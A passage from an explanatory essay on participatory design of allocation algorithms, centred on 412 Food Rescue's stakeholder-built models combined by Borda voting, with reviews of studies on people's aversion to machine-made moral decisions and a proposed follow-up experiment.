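People also tend to think an algorithm is fair when it favours them. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) describes a randomised online experiment designed to separate this tendency from the effects of procedure. It varied whether the algorithm decided in the participant's favour, whether it was biased against certain groups, and how it was developed, including who designed it and whether a human shared in the decision. Studies of participation likewise need to separate the effect of taking part from the effect of a favourable result, because people who help build an algorithm may also get results they like better.

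### Who decided what the choices would be?

Robertson and Salehi objected in 2020 that preference elicitation limits people to options someone else has chosen. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about methods that ask people to rank alternatives, since technical experts often choose those alternatives in advance. They report that critics call it "pseudo-participation" when people can only select or evaluate what designers give them.

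The objection applies only partly to the food-donation study. The features came from interviews with stakeholders, and participants could write their own rules. They also helped to decide how many votes each group should have. But every comparison assumed that one organisation would get the whole donation. Participants could not answer that the charity should split the donation, or find more drivers so that distance mattered less. When the researchers asked about other ways to combine the models, three participants said they found it hard to think of any. People who are content with a procedure may not have seen an alternative to it.

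Lee and colleagues planned an online system where participants could comment on the features, the list of stakeholders and the measures of success. This would answer part of the objection if the comments could lead to changes.

A broader criticism is that participation in AI is mostly consultation. Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory and interviewed 12 of the authors. Most projects asked people for input on particular settings of a system but did not let them make the important design decisions. The interviewees often wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or money. Some projects used proxies, including algorithms, in place of stakeholders. A model that learns a person's moral choices and votes on their behalf is also a proxy. It can extend that person's influence to thousands of decisions, but designers can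 also use it as a reason not to consult the person again.

Consulting people on a narrow, seemingly technical question can still matter. The weight on travel time, for example, helps determine whether food reaches poorer neighbourhoods. Lee and colleagues also argue that participation is not always necessary. If everyone agreed that the only goal was to shorten volunteers' trips, the charity could design the algorithm without their participation. Many people also don't want to spend five sessions on a charity's software. But an organisation overstates the community's role if it asks about one weight and then says that the community designed the algorithm.

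### Feeling heard without having power

The most serious objection is that an organisation can make people feel fairly treated without giving up any control. The evidence for this is fairly strong. In the 1990 experiment, people valued having a say even when it came too late to affect the decision. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it, even when the changes allowed were too small to improve its forecasts much. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) mentions a suggestion that even an illusion of autonomy can reduce aversion to algorithms.

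In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, participants felt more heard after the interview, although nothing they said could have changed the outcome. The chart made people trust the decision more, although the researchers had selected the profiles in it so that average support matched a result fixed in advance. They did this to study how people react to losing, but a company or government with worse intentions could use the same design.

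One reply is that being heard has value even without influence. People do not want to be treated as a row of data, and an organisation may show them real respect by listening, but only if it does listen. If it throws their answers away, anyone who feels respected because they believe their answers counted is mistaken, and would probably feel worse than before on finding out.

Another reply is that the 18 snack groups that kept the algorithm's allocation could have changed it, so their sense of control was accurate even though they didn't use that control. Fairness ratings alone would not distinguish these groups from groups given a button that did nothing, so researchers would have to examine the procedure as well as people's opinions of it to find out whether taking part gave them any power.

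Lee and colleagues saw some of these dangers in their own results. They warn that interactive tools could create the illusion that an algorithm is fair, and that designers who learn that transparency upsets the people with the smallest shares may hide the results from them instead of giving them more.

### What would count as real control

Real control means that the result would have been different if people had wanted something else. The researchers had already run 412 Food Rescue's combined algorithm on 1,760 past donations, so they could easily check this by running it again without the volunteers' models and counting how many donations would go to a different organisation. If hardly any did, the volunteers took part but had little influence on the results.

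Applying the same test to one person would be too strict, since a single vote rarely decides an election either. V6's model had about 3% of the votes, compared with about 15% for each staff member's, because participants had on average wanted the staff to have the most say. A procedure can still be fair when someone's share is small, if people have agreed to it. But telling V6 that she had designed the algorithm would be misleading.

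Influence over the weights is also not enough if others have settled everything else. Delgado and colleagues suggest asking why participation is needed, what is open to change, who takes part and in what form. By these standards, participants would have more control if they could add a feature, suggest a different way to distribute food, or bring in the clients. They would also need some say in how to judge the algorithm once it is running. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) examines how members of the public create their own fairness criteria, because experts may misinterpret people's values when translating them into measurements. For example, a volunteer might decide that the algorithm has failed if any pantry in a poor neighbourhood goes a month without a delivery.

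People who are subject to the algorithm but did not help build it need a different kind of control. A pantry that stops receiving donations should be able to ask why, challenge the decision and get an answer from someone with the authority to change it. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study valued this right more than an independent audit, which checks the system as a whole but gives no individual a way to object.

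Finally, people have more control if they can reject the algorithm altogether. The charity 412 Food Rescue already wanted an algorithm to distribute donations more equitably, and participants helped decide what kind it would be. If they had concluded that dispatchers should keep placing every donation by hand, their control would have depended heavily on whether the charity had to accept that conclusion.

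## Approving one's model but not the decisions it leads to

At 412 Food Rescue, participants had a say in the weights and in how many votes each group's models received. Fifteen of them also picked the model that best represented their thinking. Any of them could still object to where a donation went. Their model may have mispredicted their choice, other people's models may have outvoted it, or the right choice may have depended on something the features didn't include. They may also not want a machine making such decisions at all. A charity that hears only that a volunteer dislikes a decision can't tell what to change. Asking her more questions could improve a poor prediction, but it wouldn't help if her model had represented her perfectly and been outvoted.

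### When the model gets its owner wrong

A model with 90% predictive accuracy is wrong about one choice in ten, and the overall figure does not show which ones. Suppose 80 of 100 test questions are easy and 20 are hard. A model that gets 78 of the easy questions and 12 of the hard ones right is 90% accurate overall, but its 60% accuracy on the hard questions is only slightly better than a coin flip.

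Zilberstein and colleagues' heart-transplant models made most of their errors in close calls, where people also waver most. A person may therefore not mind many of their model's errors, because they could have chosen either way themselves.

But a choice can also be hard because a lot depends on it. A volunteer may care more about whether food reaches a very poor neighbourhood 50 minutes away than about any other question in the test, even if the model's scores for the two options are far apart. Lee and colleagues report how many of 50 answers each model matched, but they don't break the errors down by difficulty or importance. Researchers could easily get this breakdown by asking people to mark the questions where a wrong answer would bother them most, and scoring those separately.

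Real decisions are also likely to involve options that are more alike than the random pairs in the test. D2, a donor, and V3, a volunteer, were both struck by how similar the recommended organisations could be. A model's accuracy on random pairs probably overstates how often it would match its owner's choices from such a shortlist.

Combining many models removes some of the errors. Lee and colleagues chose their voting rule partly because some of them had shown that it works well with noisy estimates of people's preferences. Suppose 23 people's models each cast one vote between two pantries, and each model has an independent 10% chance of voting against its owner's wishes. If all 23 people prefer pantry A, the models choose B less than one time in a million. If 14 prefer A and nine prefer B, the models choose B about 8% of the time.

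This protection fails if the models make the same mistake. For example, the linear models of people who preferred mid-sized organisations would all misjudge size in similar ways, and adding more of these models to the vote would not correct the error.

### How an option that nobody ranked first can win

Lee and colleagues combined the models with the Borda rule, which turns rankings into points. If there are m options, an option earns m − k points from each model that ranks it in place k, so first place earns m − 1 points and last place earns none. The option with the most points wins.

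Suppose three people's models rank four pantries.

| Pantry | Ann's model: a > d > b > c | Ben's model: b > d > c > a | Cleo's model: c > d > a > b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| b | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| d | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Pantry d wins, although nobody ranked it first. Each of the three people could think their own model is perfect and still wish the food had gone elsewhere. The result is easy to defend, because d would beat each of the other pantries by two votes to one in a direct contest.

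Other Borda results are harder to defend. Suppose three of five models rank the pantries a > b > c and the other two rank them b > c > a. Pantry a gets 6 points, b gets 7 and c gets 2, so b wins even though most of the models put a first. If c had been closed, a would have beaten b by three votes to two. This could happen at the charity, since some organisations can't take certain kinds of food or aren't open long enough to receive a delivery. Supporters of pantry a might reasonably object that c's opening hours shouldn't affect whether a or b wins.

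Participants mostly liked the rule. Five of them discussed it at an early one-hour workshop, and the researchers asked the others about it in later interviews. The researchers' description avoided the words "democratic" and "equal", but four participants connected the rule with democratic values. Five participants liked that every organisation received a score. F1, a staff member, thought that adding up scores captured the subtleties of her thinking better than counting only first choices. V3 also felt that ranking all the organisations let people express their beliefs more faithfully.

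These comments are about how well the rule lets a voter express a view. Participants could better see what losing would be like when they tried the finished tool, which lists the 12 organisations with the most points. The list often left out every stakeholder group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see those first choices too. Some may just have been curious. But participants who asked what their group would have chosen had noticed that the combined result was different, and they may have wanted to judge whether the compromise was reasonable.

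### Whose models count most

Some models had more votes than others. All but one participant thought a group's influence should depend on its role. The researchers averaged the shares people proposed for each group, then divided each group's votes equally among its models.

| Group | Votes out of 100 | Models | Votes per model | Votes held by models whose owners left early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
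| Staff | 46 | 3 | 15.3 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | 8 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11 | 6 | 1.8 | 7.3 |

One staff member's model had more votes than all six donors' models together. Thirteen of 15 participants gave the staff the largest share because the staff run the service and know the most about it. Fourteen gave donors the smallest share or tied them for it, and the donors agreed. They reasoned that donors have no part in the process after the food leaves the building.

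In a choice between two organisations, the three staff models and any two models from recipients or volunteers could outvote the other 18. The staff cared more about travel time than the other groups did, so a volunteer who put poverty first could lose many such votes. She might have agreed to these voting shares before she knew how often they would count against her.

With a long list of options, the staff's votes are less decisive. Suppose 300 organisations are eligible for a donation, and the staff's models all rank one pantry first while everyone else's rank it 100th. That pantry gets 46 × 299 + 54 × 200 = 24,554 points. A second pantry, which every model ranks 30th, gets 100 × 270 = 27,000 points and finishes ahead. The staff could feel outvoted too, despite holding nearly half the votes.

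The last column of the table shows a different problem: the eight people who left early never approved the models that would vote on their behalf. Those models held about 19.5 of the 100 votes, including two-thirds of the donors' share. A dispute about one of these votes would not be a case of someone approving a model but rejecting its decision, because that person never approved the model. The charity could have left these models out, but then two people would have cast all the donors' votes.

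Lee and colleagues think that someone who tried to cheat by answering the questions dishonestly would be unlikely to succeed, because each model votes in many unpredictable decisions and its owner can't foresee how a changed weight would affect them. For the same reason, an honest participant who approves of a graph of eight weights has little idea which pantries will gain or lose food because of it.

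The participants agreed on most of the basic principles, so the compromises may have been fairly easy to accept. Lee and colleagues wonder what would happen in a polarised group. Voting might be the only way to reach a decision there, or people might first need to discuss their differences in public. If half of a group wants to favour patients with children and the other half thinks this is wrong, no combined ranking can satisfy both, even if every model is accurate.

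### What the dispatcher knows and the model does not

For each donation, the 412 Food Rescue algorithm takes about five seconds to recommend 12 organisations, and a dispatcher chooses one. The screen highlights any feature on which an organisation is in the top 10%, such as a high poverty rate. It also shows how each stakeholder group ranked the organisation on average, and how its Borda score compares with the highest possible score.

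Lee and colleagues suggest that this last comparison can indicate how much the participants agree, but it can mislead. The second pantry in the example above would score 90% of the maximum, which looks like strong support, even though everybody ranked 29 other organisations above it. The group rankings would show this. F3, a staff member, said she might use them to break a tie between two similar organisations but would not rely on them alone.

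Almost all participants were glad that a person would make the final decision. F1 and R5, who worked at a food pantry, acknowledged that full automation could be more efficient. But most participants thought the dispatcher might know something relevant that the features left out. F3 called the combination of computer and human "magical" and gave the example of an organisation whose people love peaches and bake peach pies. Changing the weights in her model could not have made it account for this, because it was not one of the features.

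A person can raise this kind of objection and still fully approve of the model. F3 could agree with every weight and still overrule the recommendation, just as a doctor can support a treatment guideline but depart from it for a patient with an unusual allergy. The kidney interviewees who wanted human oversight may have had similar cases in mind, though some had other worries.

If dispatchers can overrule the model and pick any of the 12, they may go on favouring the organisations they remember most easily. R2, from a recipient organisation, hoped the recommendations would reduce favouritism by dispatchers. The charity could check for this by asking dispatchers to record a reason whenever they pass over the top recommendation. If they often mention broken freezers, the researchers should add a feature for storage. If they often write only that a pantry is reliable, the charity should check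 whether other pantries have had a chance to show that they are reliable too.

### Objecting to the machine

Someone may also accept the weights, the vote and the facts but still think a machine should not make the decision. In 2018, Bigman and Gray reported nine studies of this attitude in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. In most of them, people in the US and Canada read about a decision made by either a human or a machine, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that decision-maker to make it.

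| Decision | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Parole | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 |
| Drone strike, averaged over good and bad outcomes | 1.90 | 3.53 |

The two surgery results come from separate studies with slightly different descriptions, so they are not strictly comparable. The drone study is better evidence about outcomes because it varied them at random. People approved more of both the machine and the human when the strike succeeded, but they still clearly preferred the human. Fear that machines make worse decisions therefore can't fully explain this preference.

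Bigman and Gray argue that people prefer humans to make moral decisions because they think such decisions require a mind that can both think and feel. Participants rated the machines as almost incapable of feeling, and these ratings statistically accounted for part of the preference for humans. An experiment that tried to change this perception gave weaker support. When a medical computer described its emotions in an expressive voice, people thought it somewhat more capable of feeling, but they did not find its decision clearly more acceptable (2.43, compared with 2.29 for a flat voice). Presenting the machine as more expert than the human reduced the aversion, but only when the researchers made the advantage especially obvious.

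Bigman and Gray also asked 100 people who should decide about the child's surgery. Four chose the computer alone, 32 the doctor alone, and 64 the doctor with advice from the computer. The last option resembles the arrangement at 412 Food Rescue. The study used only one scenario, and Bigman and Gray describe it as relatively inconclusive, but it suggests that many people who would not let a machine make the decision would still accept its advice.

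These participants judged fictional computers, years before most people had used a chatbot. More recent experiments still find lower trust in AI on moral questions. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, gave 1,008 people in the UK dilemmas such as whether to redirect poisonous gas so that it kills one person instead of several. Participants first gave their own judgement, then read advice from a human or an AI. They trusted the AI less, were less willing to follow it on other issues, and placed more blame on anyone who acted on its advice. The human and the AI gave the same advice for the same reasons, so the difference must come from who gave it.

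Myers and Everett found that people trusted advisers more when they agreed with them, but still trusted the AI less than the human after agreement was taken into account. Participants who agreed with an AI's advice were also less confident that they would agree again next time than those who agreed with a human's. They seem to have treated a good answer from an AI as more of a fluke. Someone who approves of one decision by their own model might likewise be reluctant to trust it with the next, though a record of 50 predictions would give them more evidence than one piece of advice.

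Participants in these studies expected AI to favour utilitarian decisions, which aim at the greatest total benefit, and often distrusted advisers who made them. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises all four studies, which had over 2,600 participants in total. Everett says there that trust depends partly on whether people are comfortable with an AI's moral reasoning, not only on accuracy. This could be a problem for linear models, because a screen that adds up points for dependents and life years looks like a calculation of total benefit. An observer might not notice if the weights came from someone who cares mainly about who has waited longest.

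*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found a similar pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries. People generally trusted human advisers more than AI, especially when the advice was utilitarian. They still shifted their own judgements towards the AI's advice, particularly when that advice was based on duties or rules.

#### Agreeing with the answer but not trusting the source

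In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants received advice from a robot or a human. Even when the robot's advice matched their own thinking, they often would not credit it with moral reasoning. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Those who followed the robot's advice gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

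In *A moral Turing test*, people read justifications that humans or language models had written for moral choices, and guessed which were which. They showed no overall preference for the human ones, and preferred the language models' in particularly difficult cases. But they agreed less with any judgement they believed came from an AI, whether or not it did. They guessed correctly less than 75% of the time, so some human writers must have lost support because readers thought an AI had written their justifications.

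The same bias could affect reactions to a learned model. A participant might approve of a choice described as "what you would have decided" but object to it when it is described as an algorithm's decision, even though the model, the vote and the recipient are the same.

People don't always prefer human advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) took dilemmas from The Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*, and compared the columnist's answers with those of GPT-4, an older language model. The 187 participants, who included ordinary readers, business students, scholars and clergy, found the two about equally useful. When they had to choose one, 57% preferred the AI's advice. People can evidently value an AI's moral advice, even though other studies find that they trust AI less as an adviser.

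#### Does the aversion extend to one's own model?

None of these experiments used a model of the participant. For Myers and Everett, part of the appeal of AI advisers is that they could offer impartial advice instead of repeating what the user already thinks, but a learned model is supposed to repeat its owner's views. Ruth might therefore trust a model of her kidney choices more than a stranger's AI, since it applies her priorities and she can check it against her answers.

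But if Bigman and Gray are right about why people object, Ruth's model would have the same defect as any other machine, because fitting weights to her choices does not enable it to feel anything. She may also see a difference between consulting it and letting it act. In the experiment on personal advisers described earlier, people refused the advisers about three times as often when the advisers would act on their own. Researchers would have to ask Ruth whether she would regard a decision by her model as her own or a machine's.

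### What the algorithm would have done with 1,760 donations

Lee and colleagues tested the combined algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of the charity's 2018 records, comparing its choices with where dispatchers had actually sent the food. One of their measures was the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if a single organisation receives them all.

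| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Donations to the median organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
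| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly, sent more of it to poorer areas, and shortened the typical trip. The charity had worried that fairer allocation would mean longer drives.

The more even distribution is not in itself evidence that the participants' models were good, because choosing recipients at random would have produced a Gini index of 32, lower than the algorithm's. The effect on poverty is more informative. The algorithm favoured poorer areas, as the participants had wanted, whereas dispatchers' choices roughly matched the mix of areas that the eligible organisations served, much as random choices would. But a simple formula written by the staff might have done as well as the 23 models people built, and Lee and colleagues did not test one.

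The simulation also left out some problems dispatchers faced. It ruled out organisations that could not accept a type of food or were not open for long enough, but it did not account for a pantry turning down a delivery because its van had broken down, or for no volunteer wanting the trip. In practice a dispatcher would also choose from the 12 recommendations, so the actual results would probably fall between the two columns.

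An algorithm that improved average outcomes would still not satisfy everyone. One organisation had received 59 donations in five months, but under the algorithm no organisation would have received more than 20. It would therefore have lost at least 39 donations, or nearly two a week. It may have been getting too much, or it may have been the only place that could take food at short notice and hand it out the same evening. Someone from that organisation could have built a model that favours poorer areas, approved of it, and still been dismayed by how many donations the organisation lost.

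The study can't show how participants would react to such a loss, because the charity had not yet started using the algorithm. In the last session, the researchers asked participants how well the recommendations reflected their own models, but did not publish a count of the answers. They planned to consider measuring stakeholders' satisfaction once the system was in use.

### Measuring both kinds of endorsement in the same people

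A study could separate the reasons for objecting by having people judge a model of themselves and then a selected set of its decisions. Suppose 160 volunteers, donors and pantry workers each answer enough comparisons to fit a model, and then another 100 from which the researchers select the decisions. A model that is 90% accurate would get about ten of these wrong, enough errors to choose from.

Participants would say separately whether the model describes how they choose and whether they would want a charity to follow it. Half should answer these questions before judging any of its decisions and half afterwards, since a decision they dislike may change their opinion of the model.

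Each person would then judge 20 decisions, five of each kind in this table. In every case the person has already said that pantry A should get the food.

| Kind of case | Person's own model | Decision shown | Possible reason for objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees | A | A | A machine made the decision |
| Model error | B | B, chosen by the person's model alone | The model mispredicted the person |
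| Outvoted | A | B, chosen by the combined models | Other people's models won |
| Missing fact | A | A, after which the person learns that A's freezer is broken | The features left something out |

Approval in the first row is the baseline, and the drop from it to each other row shows how much that row's problem matters. For example, people who endorse their model might approve of 90% of the decisions in the first row, 80% of the model errors, 75% of the decisions where others outvoted them, and 30% of those with a missing fact. In that case, the charity should spend its money on giving dispatchers better information rather than on asking participants more questions.

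To measure aversion to machines, the researchers could tell half the participants that a dispatcher made the decisions in the first row and the other half that their model did. To make both statements true, a dispatcher could judge the same cases independently, and whenever the dispatcher and the model both chose A, a coin toss could determine which of them had the final say. With 80 people in each half, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60% approval, even if each person judged only one such decision.

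These judgements would still be about decisions on a screen, so the charity could then use the combined algorithm for three months, with a dispatcher free to overrule it. Each week it would tell each participant about some real donations, including ones their model had voted against. At the end, participants would answer the same questions about their model and its decisions. The group should include people from pantries that now receive less food, and anyone should be able to withdraw their model at any time. If some participants still say their model represents them well but no longer let it vote, the researchers should ask them which deliveries changed their minds.
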